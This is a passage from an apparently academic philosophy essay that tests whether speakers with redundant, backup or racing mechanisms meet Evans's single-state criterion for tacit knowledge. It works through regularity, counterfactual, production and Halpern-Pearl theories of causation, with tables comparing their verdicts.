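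Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample of Hall's lacks this stepwise pattern and is therefore a better objection to the influence theory than one of Schaffer's. The case of the watchful M2 that never stands down would also lack the pattern if M2 could take over without any delay or other trace. An ordinary M2 would take over late, and a difference in timing is enough for M1 to influence the response directly, so on this theory only a perfect backup would deprive M1 of its causal role.

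### Mackie's condition

Regularity theories start from sufficiency. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what experts mean when they say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. It was not necessary, because an overturned stove could have started the fire, and it was not sufficient, because without inflammable material nothing would have burned. It was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. Mackie shortened this to "INUS condition", after the initials. Against a background that he called the causal field, such as the history of this house, a result P occurs if and only if

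AX or Y,

where A is the short-circuit, X is whatever else had to accompany it, and Y covers all the other sufficient conditions. To say that A caused P is then often to claim four things: that A is at least an INUS condition of P, that A was present, that X was present, and that every sufficient condition in Y that does not include A was absent.

If A is M1's activity in the simultaneous speaker and X is her state for "F" together with her hearing, then Y includes M2's activity with the same X. Both conditions hold, so the fourth claim is false of M1 and, for the same reason, of M2. Mackie drew this conclusion about a man whose heart two bullets pierce at once, and he thought it agreed with our hesitation to say of either bullet that it caused the death. He added that we are free to adopt a rule on which each bullet did.

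Mackie's treatment of preemption is less successful. In one case he discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their organization would have sent others. Mackie held that Smith and Jones caused the crime, because the rival sufficient condition includes their not acting, which did not happen. By the same reasoning, M1 causes the backup speaker's responses. But his formula does not quite support this verdict. Let Z be everything M2 needs to work. M1's activity together with X guarantees the response, and so does the absence of M1's activity together with Z. X and Z together therefore guarantee the response whether or not M1 is active. Both X and Z hold, and neither includes M1's activity, so a sufficient condition without M1 is present and the fourth claim fails. Dropping that claim would be worse, since M2's being in working order would then qualify as a cause.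 Lewis complained more generally in 1973 that regularity theories tend to confuse genuine causes with preempted ones.

The race speaker raises the same difficulty in another form. Mackie discussed a man whose condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke at 4.55 and death at five, but who has an unrelated heart attack at 4.50 and dies at five. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, Mackie said, it removed part of the rival condition, so it was the cause. When M1 finishes first, however, it removes nothing that M2 needs to guarantee a response within one second. If we describe the effect as a response within one second, both conditions are complete and neither mechanism caused it. If we describe it as a response at exactly 300 milliseconds, only M1 was sufficient, so M1 caused it. Under either description, no state causes all ten.

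Mackie also gave an account of general causal statements, which fits a standing capacity better. On this account, "Eating sweets causes tooth decay" means only that eating sweets is an INUS condition of decay in people who have teeth. It can be true even though some people who eat sweets have sound teeth and some people's teeth decay for other reasons, and it implies nothing about what was present on a particular occasion. If the field is a given speaker whenever she hears a sentence with "a", then in the simultaneous, backup and race speakers, M1's being in working order is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for the right response to each of the ten sentences, and so is M2's. The same is true of D1 in the divided speaker for only five sentences, and of L3 in the list speaker for only one. This version of regularity theory therefore passes all three redundant speakers and fails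 the divided and list speakers, as one would hope. But it also passes the list speaker who has an unused M2 in reserve, so it too faces the worry that a mechanism could give her knowledge without ever doing anything.

### Production, and whether each of two causes counts

Hall argues that the trouble comes from treating causation as a single relation. He distinguishes dependence, which is the but-for relation, from production, in which one event helps to bring about another. Production is transitive, it runs through a continuous series of intermediate events, and whether it occurs is fixed by the process itself and the laws. Suppose that heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since without it the forest would already have burned, but the rain did not produce the fire. Suzy, by contrast, produces a shattering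 that does not depend on her.

Evans's idea that the state behind "a" produces the regular behaviour fits production better than dependence. All ten responses might depend on a component that protects M1 by suppressing a signal that would have jammed it, as the fire depends on the rain, even if that component has nothing to do with John. If production is the relevant relation, M1 qualifies in the backup speaker however watchful M2 is, and the winner qualifies each time in the race speaker. In the simultaneous speaker M1 and M2 should both qualify, because each process is just as it would be if the other were absent. McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* also traces the puzzle of overdetermination to a confusion between two concepts of cause, one that ignores what happens to be relevant or salient to us and one that takes it into account.

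Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, gives the fullest defence of the claim that each simultaneous cause counts separately. Suppose two rocks hit a window at the same time and it breaks. Schaffer points out that on the simple but-for theory and Mackie's theory, only the two throws together caused the breakage, whereas quasi-dependence makes each throw a cause. He argues that each throw does what we expect of causes. Knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the breakage, throwing one rock harder would change how the window breaks, and we would blame each thrower. Andreas and Guenther (2022) also count each simultaneous cause separately. Their test removes the information about whether the effect occurs and asks whether the effect follows once the candidate cause is put back, and each of two simultaneous causes passes.

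Schaffer takes one of his arguments, about memory, from the philosopher Louis Loeb. To remember a name you learned last year, your having known it then must cause your knowing it now. Suppose that the name comes back to you at the moment a friend whispers it. Loeb and Schaffer both think that you have still remembered it, although the whisper alone would have been enough for you to know it. If that is right, your earlier knowledge was a cause in its own right. Loeb concluded that we need a broad notion of cause for memory and a narrower one for killing and coercion, because he found it unclear that each of two simultaneous agents killed or coerced the victim. Schaffer thinks one notion will do. Lewis feared that notions as broad as Loeb's do not match any ordinary sense of the word "cause". But the argument needs only the part on which Loeb and Schaffer agree. Evans's criterion, like the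 condition on memory, makes a state of mind depend on its causes, and in the example a second sufficient cause does not stop you from remembering. It is hard to see why a second mechanism should rule out the simultaneous speaker's knowledge of "a".

Someone who prefers the alternative can say that M1 and M2 together cause her responses. Lewis noted that this larger cause is always available, though whether a pair can meet the demand for a single state is a separate question. Strandin, in *Specificity and Redundant Causation*, appeals instead to less specific facts, such as the fact that at least one of the two acted. We cannot dismiss her case as an oddity, because, as Schaffer observes, the same structure occurs whenever a cause is bigger than it needs to be, as when either half of a large rock would have broken the window.

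### The verdicts side by side

None of these theories has won general acceptance, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no existing account gives a complete reductive analysis of causation. The table shows whether, on each theory, a single state causes all ten responses. "Stated" means that the theory's author (Lewis, for but-for dependence) gave the corresponding verdict for a parallel example, and only its application to speakers is new. "Inferred" means that the verdict follows from the definition but is not backed by an author's verdict on a parallel example. For the race speaker, "stated" covers only the choice of cause in a single race. On every theory in the table, the single-state speaker passes and the divided and list speakers fail.

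| Theory | Simultaneous speaker | Backup speaker | Race speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | No (stated) | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| Chains of dependence, 1973 | No, unless M1 and M2 jointly cause an intermediate event (stated) | Yes, M1, if M2 stands down early enough (stated) | No (stated) |
| Quasi-dependence, 1986 | Yes, both M1 and M2 (stated) | Yes, M1 (stated) | No, the winner differs (stated) |
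| Influence, 2000 | Yes, both M1 and M2 (inferred) | Yes, M1 (stated) | No, the winner differs (stated); perhaps yes if every race is close (inferred) |
| Mackie's condition, particular responses | No, unless we add a rule (stated) | Yes, M1 (stated); no if we apply the formula strictly (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Mackie's condition, standing capacity | Yes, both M1 and M2 (inferred) | Yes, both M1 and M2 (inferred) | Yes, both M1 and M2 (inferred) |
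| Production | Yes, both M1 and M2 (inferred) | Yes, M1 (inferred) | No, the winner differs (inferred) |

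## Verdicts from Halpern and Pearl's causal models

Several of these verdicts depend on details that the stories leave open, such as how early M2 stands down, or whether two signals make a state fire differently from one. The approach that the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl proposed in *Causes and Explanations* requires such details first. One writes equations for how the situation works, then calculates the verdict using their definition of causation. They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Their examples are forest fires, bottles and elections, so the calculations for speakers are new, although the simultaneous and race speakers have the same equations as two of their cases.

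### Equations for a speaker

Take the simultaneous speaker when she hears "Fa". Let the variable M1 be 1 if her first mechanism retrieves John and 0 if it doesn't, and let M2 do the same for the second. R is 1 if she judges the sentence correctly. Since either mechanism is enough,

R = max(M1, M2).

The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, where the right side determines the left. Stopping her from judging would therefore set R to 0 but leave M1 and M2 unchanged. Each equation represents a mechanism that one could change without changing the others. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting M1 to 0 gives R = max(0, 1) = 1, so she would still have judged correctly, which is the but-for test's result.

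Her hearing and her state for "F" do not appear in the equation. Halpern and Pearl would put them in the context, the background that a model takes for granted, and on their definition nothing in the context can be a cause. This removes hearing from the list of common causes, but only because the modeler chose to leave it out of the equation.

Halpern and Pearl argue that defining causation with models that already contain causal information isn't circular, because the equations record general facts, such as that lightning can start fires, and the definition uses these to find what caused a particular fire. Similarly, a speaker's equations describe her standing capacity, and the definition uses them to find what caused one of her responses. Halpern and Pearl remark that many of the difficulties disappear if we ask only whether one variable could affect another. By that test, M1 and M2 could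 both affect all ten outputs in the simultaneous, backup and race speakers, as they could on Mackie's account of general causal statements.

### Three versions of the definition

On every version, one or more events together are a cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all occurred.
2. Some suitable intervention on the events changes the outcome.
3. No part of the cause is superfluous, which means that no smaller selection of the events meets the first two conditions. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a forest fire.

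The versions differ over which interventions are suitable. In the but-for test, we change the candidate cause and let every other variable follow its equation. Halpern and Pearl also allow us to hold some other variables fixed while we change the candidate. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, we may hold them at values they did not actually have, so we can ask whether the response would have depended on M1 if M2 had been silent.

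That freedom alone would make Billy's late throw a cause of the shattering, so these versions add a second test. The outcome must still occur when we leave the candidate cause as it was and give the other variables their new values. It must also still occur if we then return any of the remaining variables, which trace the process from cause to outcome, to their actual values.

The 2005 version makes this test harder to pass, in response to an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. The 2001 version makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. From 2005 on, the outcome must also occur when we change only some of the other variables. If we change only C's shooting, the prisoner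 lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

In the 2015 version we may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. The second condition is then that, for some set of variables W with actual values w, and some alternative value x′ of the candidate X,

[X ← x′, W ← w] makes the outcome false.

Halpern motivates this by how we argue about Suzy and Billy. We appeal to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The extra test is no longer needed, because the actual outcome follows when the cause and the other things held fixed keep their actual values. He also proves that any part of a cause on the 2015 version is a cause on both earlier versions, but the earlier versions also count as causes some events that are not part of any cause on the 2015 version.

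### Two mechanisms that act together

For the simultaneous speaker, the earlier versions let us hold M2 at 0, and R then has the same value as M1. M1 also passes the second test, because when M1 is 1 the response occurs whatever the value of M2. M1 is therefore a cause, and so is M2 by the same argument. The equation is the same for all ten sentences, so she has two states that each cause all ten responses, and she meets the demand for at least one.

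The 2015 version does not let us hold M2 at 0, because its actual value was 1. With M2 at 1, setting M1 to 0 does not change the response. Setting both to 0 does, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair is the cause and M1 and M2 are each part of it. No single state causes her ten responses, unless the pair counts as a single state.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. If being part of a cause is enough for Evans's purposes, M1 qualifies for all ten responses. The divided and list speakers still fail, because D1 is not part of a cause of outputs 6 to 10, and L1 is part of a cause of only one output.

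There is also a case for the stricter verdict. Suppose that we include the state for "F" as a variable P, so that R = 1 only if P = 1 and at least one of M1 and M2 is 1. On the earlier versions, M1, M2 and P are three causes with the same status, although the response needs P but only one of M1 and M2. On the 2015 version there are two causes, P and the pair M1 and M2. Halpern thinks it is arguably a merit of his version that it distinguishes cases where both factors are needed from cases where either is enough. Here it also restores Evans's count of two for each response.

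### Backups and races

The backup speaker needs a variable for whether M2 fires. As long as M2 is in working order, it fires only if M1 does not:

M2 = 1 − M1, and R = max(M1, M2).

The actual values are M1 = 1, M2 = 0 and R = 1. We may hold M2 at its actual value, and if we then set M1 to 0, R becomes 0. So M1 is a cause on the 2015 version and, by Halpern's theorem, on the earlier ones too. M2's firing cannot be a cause because it did not happen. The fact that M2 was in working order is not a cause either, because changing it alone leaves R at 1. Changing it together with M1 would change R, but changing M1 is enough when M2 is held at 0. M1 is therefore the only state that causes all ten responses.

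This verdict holds however late M2 stands down. Even if M2 monitors M1 up to the last step, M2 still does not fire, and when we hold that fact fixed, the effect depends on M1. On Lewis's 1973 theory, by contrast, M1 stops counting as a cause once the backup is good enough.

For the race speaker, let the first sentence be the one on which M1 needs 300 milliseconds and M2 needs 340. Let M1 and M2 now say whether each mechanism starts, and let A1 and A2 say whether its answer arrives while the question is still open. Then

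A1 = M1,
A2 = 1 if M2 = 1 and A1 = 0, and otherwise 0,
R = max(A1, A2).

Both mechanisms start, so A1 is 1 and A2 is 0. Holding A2 at 0 and setting M1 to 0 makes R 0, so M1 is a cause. Setting M2 to 0 leaves R at 1 whichever variables we hold at their actual values, and M2 cannot be part of a larger cause with M1 because it would be superfluous. The earlier versions give the same verdicts, by the calculation that excludes Billy's throw. For the third sentence, M2 is faster and the equations for A1 and A2 are swapped. M1 therefore causes six of the ten responses and M2 the other four, so no single state causes all ten on any version.

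One may suspect that A1 and A2 build the answer in, since they nearly name the winner. Halpern and Pearl had the same worry about the bottle. They thought it "borders on cheating" to use a variable whose values are "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", and to show that nothing so blatant is needed they also gave a model that mentions only times. For the speaker, let S300 and S340 say whether the response is settled by each time, and let A340 say whether an answer that arrives at 340 milliseconds takes effect:

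S300 = M1,
A340 = 1 if M2 = 1 and S300 = 0, and otherwise 0,
S340 = max(S300, A340).

If we hold A340 at its actual value of 0 and set M1 to 0, S340 becomes 0. So M1 is a cause of the response being settled by 340 milliseconds, although M2 would have settled it by then anyway. Halpern and Pearl point out that in such a model Suzy's throw causes the bottle to be broken at the later time, even though the throw doesn't hasten that outcome and no chain of dependence connects the two. M1's causal role in the race therefore does not require treating a response at 300 milliseconds and a response at 340 as different events.

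### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

If the variables for timing are left out, the race speaker's equation becomes R = max(M1, M2), the same as the simultaneous speaker's. M1 and M2 are each a cause of all ten responses on the earlier versions of the definition, and each is part of a cause on the 2015 version. So on the earlier versions she meets the demand in the simple model but fails it in the detailed one, although nothing about her has changed.

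Halpern and Pearl drew a general lesson from the corresponding result about the bottle. To argue that one candidate rather than the other caused the outcome, one needs a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause, such as the side on which the bullet entered the body in a murder trial. They call the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents what we want to reason about. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgments of actual causation are to that extent subjective, but denies that causation itself must be completely subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add that once we have chosen suitable variables, the equations that hold between them are an objective matter.

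This leaves too much freedom for Evans. Someone could describe the list speaker with one variable for whether she can deal with "a". That variable would cause all ten of her responses, so the demand would exclude nobody. But if each equation stands for a mechanism that one could alter separately, this model is a bad one, because L1 can fail while L2 works and a single variable hides all ten mechanisms. The simple model of the race speaker doesn't have this fault, because it includes both M1 and M2 and omits only the timing.

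Leaving out the timing seems legitimate if we want to explain why she responds correctly to all ten sentences, because a lead of 40 milliseconds has no bearing on that. It does not seem legitimate if we want to explain her response to "Fa" on Tuesday. We cannot tell from the equations which of these Evans wanted to explain, so in choosing the variables we are again choosing whether to explain particular responses or a standing capacity.

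The verdict on the simultaneous speaker depends just as much on which variables the model includes. Halpern discusses a forest fire that lightning or a dropped match alone would have started, and he adds variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". If we add the corresponding variables for the speaker, we can hold "M1 only" and "M2 only" at their actual value of 0. If we then set M1 to 0, "both" becomes 0 and so does R. On the 2015 version, M1 is now a cause by itself, and so is M2. Halpern thinks such variables are appropriate if we care how the fire came about, or if two sources make a fiercer fire. The second reason matches Lewis's remark that a state may fire more vigorously when it receives two signals.

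But suppose we add just "M2 only". Then M1 is the sole cause on all three versions, and M2 is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this result in the forest example by saying that such a model shows we care only whether lightning was responsible. I find that hard to accept for a speaker whose two mechanisms are exactly alike. She would satisfy even a criterion that demands exactly one common cause, and we could pick which mechanism it was.

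The verdict also depends on which values the variables can take. Suppose M1 and M2 can each retrieve the wrong person, and that a conflict between them would leave the speaker unable to judge. If M1 had retrieved Harry while M2 retrieved John, she would have made no judgement. M1 and M2 therefore both pass the plain but-for test, which is enough to make each a cause on every version of the definition.

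| Model of the simultaneous speaker | Causes on the 2001 and 2005 versions | Causes on the 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 and R only | M1; M2 | The pair |
| Add "M1 only", "M2 only" and "both" | M1; M2 | M1; M2 |
| Add "M2 only" | M1 | M1 |
| Allow wrong retrievals, which would block the judgement | M1; M2 | M1; M2 |

In all four models she has at least one state that causes, or is part of what causes, all ten responses. The stronger claims, that there is exactly one such state or that it is a cause by itself, hold in some rows but not in others.

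### Half the responsibility each

Causes of the same outcome may differ in how much the outcome depended on them. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure this by the smallest number k of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on the cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1), and anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter for the winner has degree 1.

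In the simultaneous speaker, the response depends on M1 once we change M2, and vice versa, so M1 and M2 each have degree of responsibility 1/2 for each response. S in the single-state speaker has degree 1. M1 in the backup speaker also has degree 1 if holding M2 silent doesn't count as a change. Chockler and Halpern note that in the parallel case of Suzy and Billy, this means supposing that Suzy doesn't throw and that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. By the same reasoning, M1's degree in the backup speaker falls to 1/2.

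One might hope to turn these numbers into degrees of tacit knowledge. The simultaneous speaker would then have the rule to some extent, even if she has no single cause in the full sense. For the race speaker, the table below uses the model with timing, which lets us hold the losing answer at its actual value.

| Speaker and state | Degree for each of the ten outputs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
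| Single-state, S | 1 on all ten | 1 | 1 |
| Simultaneous, M1 | 1/2 on all ten | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup, M1 | 1 on all ten | 1 | 1 |
| Race, M1 | 1 on six, 0 on four | 0.6 | 0 |
| Divided, D1 | 1 on five, 0 on five | 0.5 | 0 |
| List, L1 | 1 on one, 0 on nine | 0.1 | 0 |

The average degree doesn't help, because it gives the simultaneous speaker's M1 the same score as D1, which can do nothing with half the sentences. The lowest degree does better, but only because it is above zero exactly when one state is a cause of all ten, which was the original question. Its size is misleading. If a speaker had ten equally good mechanisms for "a", each would score 1/10, although she would be the last to lose the word. Chockler and Halpern themselves treat low degrees as a sign of fault tolerance. If three states of a program each secure some required result, each has degree 1/3, and the program still gets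 the result if any two fail.

A related measure, Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, comes closer. It is designed to handle uncertainty, and is roughly the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that an agent thinks possible. Suppose we replace the agent's uncertainty with real chances, and M1 wins the race on any sentence six times in ten. M1's expected degree is then 0.6 for each of the ten sentences, while D1's is still 0 for five of them. So the race speaker has a state that matters to all ten, which is the result we want for her standing capacity. The measure also gives reasonable results for the speaker who relies on ten list mechanisms and has M2 in reserve. M2 scores 0 if it never acts, and 0.1 if it takes over on one hearing in ten.

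But each of the ten equally good mechanisms in the speaker best protected against losing one also scores 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish a state that seldom does anything from one that always acts together with others, and only the first case is any evidence that the speaker does not work by the rule. Responsibility is a poor measure of what she knows, although it is a good measure of how much losing a mechanism would affect her.

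### Where preemption begins

The verdicts on the backup and race speakers depend on distinguishing preempted causes from causes that acted alongside others. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the 2015 version draws this distinction in the wrong place. In the example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose passes the but-for test, and Jane's is not part of a cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, neither dose passes the test alone, and Jane's becomes part of the cause. Whether Jane's dose is part of a cause thus depends on what else Julie could have done.

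The same thing can happen inside a speaker. Suppose that the state for "F" needs one unit of signal, and that M1 always supplies half a unit and M2 a whole one. On the 2015 version, M2 is a cause of all ten responses if it could have been entirely silent. If it could only have dropped to half strength, no single state is a cause, and the cause is again a pair. Her tacit knowledge would then depend, strangely, on how far M2's signal could have dropped.

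Dyrkolbotn proposes that "preemption requires proof", meaning that we should treat a candidate as a cause unless some variable that is not itself a cause of the outcome shows that the candidate was blocked. Billy's throw counts as preempted because his rock did not hit the bottle. Jane's poison counts as a cause because nothing shows that Julie's dose stopped it from working. M2 in the backup speaker is preempted because it did not fire, and the loser of each race is preempted because its answer came too late.

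The proposal gives a less welcome result for the speaker who would follow M1 if M1 and M2 disagreed. Both mechanisms run to completion and retrieve John. On the 2015 version, M1 is the only cause, provided that it could have retrieved Harry, because if it had, she would have judged that Harry was bald. There is no evidence that anything blocked M2, so on Dyrkolbotn's principle M2 is a cause too. Anyone who thinks the soldiers advanced only because of the major will find the principle too strict.

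Going back to an earlier version does not remove the difficulty. Dyrkolbotn gives a case in which two doses of an antidote together act as poison, and on the 2005 version someone who gives real poison alongside them is not a cause of the death. The 2001 version gets this case right but counts too many things as causes in other cases. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. On the earlier versions, the second company is a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the first company's only alternative was to dump nothing. Halpern doubts that the second company's legal position should depend on what the first could have done.

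### Whether normal workings count as causes

Some of the trouble may come from using equations alone. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, described a serious defect in the definition and repaired it by adding a theory of defaults, which are things we expect to be the case unless something interferes. Halpern and Hitchcock motivate the addition with the example of a neighbour who does not water someone's flowers during a heatwave. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or if the neighbour had watered them. The two factors play the same part in the equations, yet several philosophers say that the weather killed the flowers and the neighbour did not.

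Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. People who agree about a model's equations can still disagree about causes because they rank situations differently, and one event can be more of a cause than another. Experiments have found that normality does influence what people call a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open whether it should.

The normality ranking does not always help. Suppose an engineer switches a train from one track to another and both tracks are blocked further on. The earlier versions count the switching as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because they let us suppose that the first track was clear. Schumacher pointed out that normality cannot rule out this verdict, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. Halpern shows that the 2015 version avoids the verdict without any ranking, though he still uses normality in other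 cases, including one in which an assassin poisons a cup of coffee only because a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. The equations make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, but only if we imagine that the bodyguard does nothing and the assassin poisons the coffee anyway.

For tacit knowledge, ranking situations by normality does more harm than good. On these accounts, we ignore situations less normal than the actual one. When a healthy single-state speaker hears "a", S normally acts, so we ignore any situation in which S fails. S then does not count as a cause of her responses, and the clearest example of tacit knowledge fails Evans's test. Evans wanted to explain something that regularly goes right, and normality is better suited to finding out what went wrong.

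We could choose a ranking on which only situations that break the speaker's own equations are abnormal, so that a failure of S is not. S is then a cause again. But the backup speaker's M1 counted as a cause on the 2015 version only because we could suppose that M1 failed and M2, though in working order, stayed silent. That situation breaks her equations, so this ranking makes it abnormal. If we exclude it, the smallest change that removes her response is for M1 to fail and M2 to be out of order. The cause of each response is then M1 together with M2's being in working order, which makes M2 as much a part of the cause as M1, even though M2 has never done anything.

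## Whether two mechanisms can count as one state

On several theories, the pair of M1 and M2 causes the simultaneous speaker's responses. Evans asked for a single state, so the pair meets his demand only if it counts as one state. The most natural defence of his criterion is that it does, because M1 and M2 both realize the single state of linking "a" to John.

A kind of state is multiply realizable if quite different physical structures can each be an instance of it. Hunger is a common example. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike ours, but it can still be hungry, since a state counts as hunger mostly because of what it does. If Evans's states are like this, it doesn't matter that M1 and M2 sit in different parts of the brain, because Evans's demand concerns what the speaker's wiring does. The two mechanisms can then count as one state, just as a building connected to the mains and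 to a generator has two sources of electricity but one state of having power.

### One link to John, realized twice

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Davies's reply to his own nutrient case, which supports this defence. Davies denied that supplies insensitive to information could give a speaker the axioms, and in doing so he separated two levels of description. The information-processing level covers what information a system uses and what it does with it, and the physiological level covers the cells and supplies that make this possible. If structure at the physiological level cannot give a speaker a rule, it would be odd if duplication at that level could take one away.

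Anatomy does not settle how many states there are either. Wright complained that Evans gave no account of when neurophysiological states are the same and when they are distinct. He also thought it a mistake to treat neurophysiology as the final authority, because we would use evidence about how speakers gain and lose the ability to understand sentences to decide which neurophysiological theory to accept.

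The usual argument for multiple realization, however, compares different creatures. It supports the claim that your state and mine can be of the same kind although our brains differ. It does not follow that two realizations in one head make one state, since they could be two states of the same kind. Evans was counting states of a single subject, so the defence has to say that he was counting kinds of state. Wright notes in passing that one may think of the physical states either as constituting a speaker's dispositions or as underlying them. On the first view, the simultaneous speaker has two dispositions to link "a" to John, whereas on the second she can have one disposition with two bases, which is what the defence needs. Evans's "full-blooded" sense of "disposition" fits the first view a little better, since he thought that to ascribe a disposition is to ascribe the underlying state.

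The defence also has to show that the one state causes something. Strandin offers a way to do this by treating facts, rather than events, as causes. Suppose two magicians each cast a spell that will turn a prince into a frog at midnight, and the result would be the same if only one did. Neither spell was needed, but it was necessary that one magician or the other cast a spell. On Strandin's view that either-or fact is the cause, and we can state it naturally as "some magician cast the spell". Hugh Mellor said the same of a climber, Don, who dies because he falls or is shot. Mackie and Lewis both noticed that the either-or condition is necessary for the effect when neither candidate alone is, but neither would accept it as a cause.

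The speaker's either-or state is having at least one of M1 and M2 in working order. Without it, she would get none of the ten sentences right. This is true of the simultaneous, backup and race speakers, so all three now meet the demand even on simple but-for dependence, a test they all failed before.

One may object that the either-or state only adds a third candidate to a case that already had too many causes. If M1 is enough for the response, there seems to be no causal role left for the either-or state. The same argument threatens ordinary explanations by states of mind, since some physical state is always enough for the movement that a decision explains. Strandin answers that the two causes don't compete because they have different effects. M1's finishing at 300 milliseconds explains why the response came at 300 milliseconds, and the either-or state explains why she responded correctly,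 which is what Evans wanted to explain.

### The list as one state

But if M1 and M2 may count as one state, perhaps the list speaker's ten entries, L1 to L10, may too. She would then have a single state behind all ten responses, her list of sentences containing "a". If that whole state had been missing, she would have got none of them right.

The collapse is worse for the whole language. The list speaker has a hundred entries, which we can arrange in a square with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. If we call each row and each column a state, there are twenty states. The entry for "Fa" lies in one row and one column, so two states are involved in her response to "Fa", and each state is involved in ten responses. This matches Evans's count. Davies had to invent nutrients to give a list this structure, but if any collection of entries is a state, the list already has it.

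Banning either-or states would not help. Strandin points out that nearly every ordinary fact is equivalent to a long either-or statement. "Doris sneezed in the bedroom" means only that she sneezed there in the first minute of the day, or the second, and so on. Similarly, "M1 is in working order" covers countless slightly different arrangements of cells, any of which would do. If being equivalent to an either-or statement disqualified a state, S would be disqualified too.

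Heal's version of the mirror constraint requires a separate element in the person for each proposition of the theory. Every row overlaps every column, so the list speaker can have ten separate states for names or ten for predicates, but not all twenty. The constraint still allows her the single row for "a". To exclude that row, we need a reason why L1 to L10 do not make up one state when M1 and M2 do.

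### Enough for each output, and needed for each

The simplest reason to treat M1 and M2 differently from the ten entries is that M1 and M2 can each produce all ten outputs, while L1 can produce only one. So we might count a collection as one state only if each part can produce every output in the pattern on its own. The ten entries fail this test, and so do the divided speaker's D1 and D2.

This condition is too strict, because S has parts as well. S might consist of a component that registers "a" and a store that holds John, neither of which could do anything alone. The condition must therefore apply only to parts that are alternatives to each other, not to parts that work together. With that restriction it gives the right results, but it also makes the defence less necessary. A mechanism that is enough for all ten outputs already meets the demand for at least one state, if that demand concerns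 a standing capacity. Treating M1 and M2 as one state helps only if we insist on exactly one state, or if on our theory of causation neither mechanism is a cause by itself.

Another proposal uses Halpern and Pearl's requirement that no part of a cause be superfluous. We have seen that, on the 2015 version of their definition, M1 and M2 meet this requirement as a pair for each of the ten outputs. But the ten entries together are not a cause of any output. For example, changing L1 alone removes the response to "Fa", so the other nine entries are superfluous.

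This works only if the model gives each part its own variable, since a single variable for the whole list has no parts that could be superfluous. The objection to a single variable was that it hides ten things that can fail separately. But M1 and M2 can also fail separately, and the defence of Evans treats them as one state. A rule against combining things that can fail separately would therefore apply to both speakers.

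The two cases differ in whether grouping conditions together loses information about the outputs. M1 and M2 can be in four conditions: both work, only M1 works, only M2 works, or neither works. The speaker gets all ten sentences right in the first three and none right in the fourth, so a variable for "at least one works" fully predicts the outputs, however the brain realizes its value. The ten entries can be in 1,024 conditions, each with different outputs, because each missing entry removes a different sentence. A variable with only two values must either group together conditions with different outputs or ignore 1,022 of them. Even the divided speaker has four conditions with four different results.

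| Candidate for the single state | Enough for each of the ten outputs? | Needed for each of the ten outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| S works | Yes | Yes |
| M1 works (simultaneous speaker) | Yes | No |
| Both M1 and M2 work | Yes | No |
| At least one of M1 and M2 works | Yes | Yes |
| All ten entries work | Yes | No |
| At least one of the ten entries works | No | Yes |

"Enough" in the table assumes that the speaker hears the sentence and that nothing else in her is broken. The either-or state built from M1 and M2 behaves just as S does, but neither state built from the ten entries does. That is a fairly good reason to treat the two collections differently, and it doesn't depend on calling one of them natural.

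But an opponent can use a single variable with 1,024 values, one for each possible condition of the list. This variable leaves nothing out, and changing it can change any of the ten outputs, so it seems to be a common cause of all of them. To exclude it, we have to say that it contains too much information.

### A cause that fits its effect

Strandin builds on Stephen Yablo's account of how a cause can be too specific or too general for its effect. Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a red triangle that happens to be scarlet. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it is too specific to be the cause, because she would also have pecked at crimson. Its being coloured is too general, because she would not have pecked at green. The cause is its being red, which Yablo called proportional to the effect.

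The condition of the whole list is too specific to be the proportional cause of the list speaker's response to "Fa", because she would have given the same response if L2 had been missing. The proportional cause is that L1 works, and for "Ga" it is that L2 works, so her ten outputs have ten different proportional causes. For the simultaneous speaker, M1's working is too specific, because M2 would have produced the same response. The proportional cause is the state in which at least one of the two mechanisms works, and that state is the same for all ten sentences, which is the result the defence needed from proportionality.

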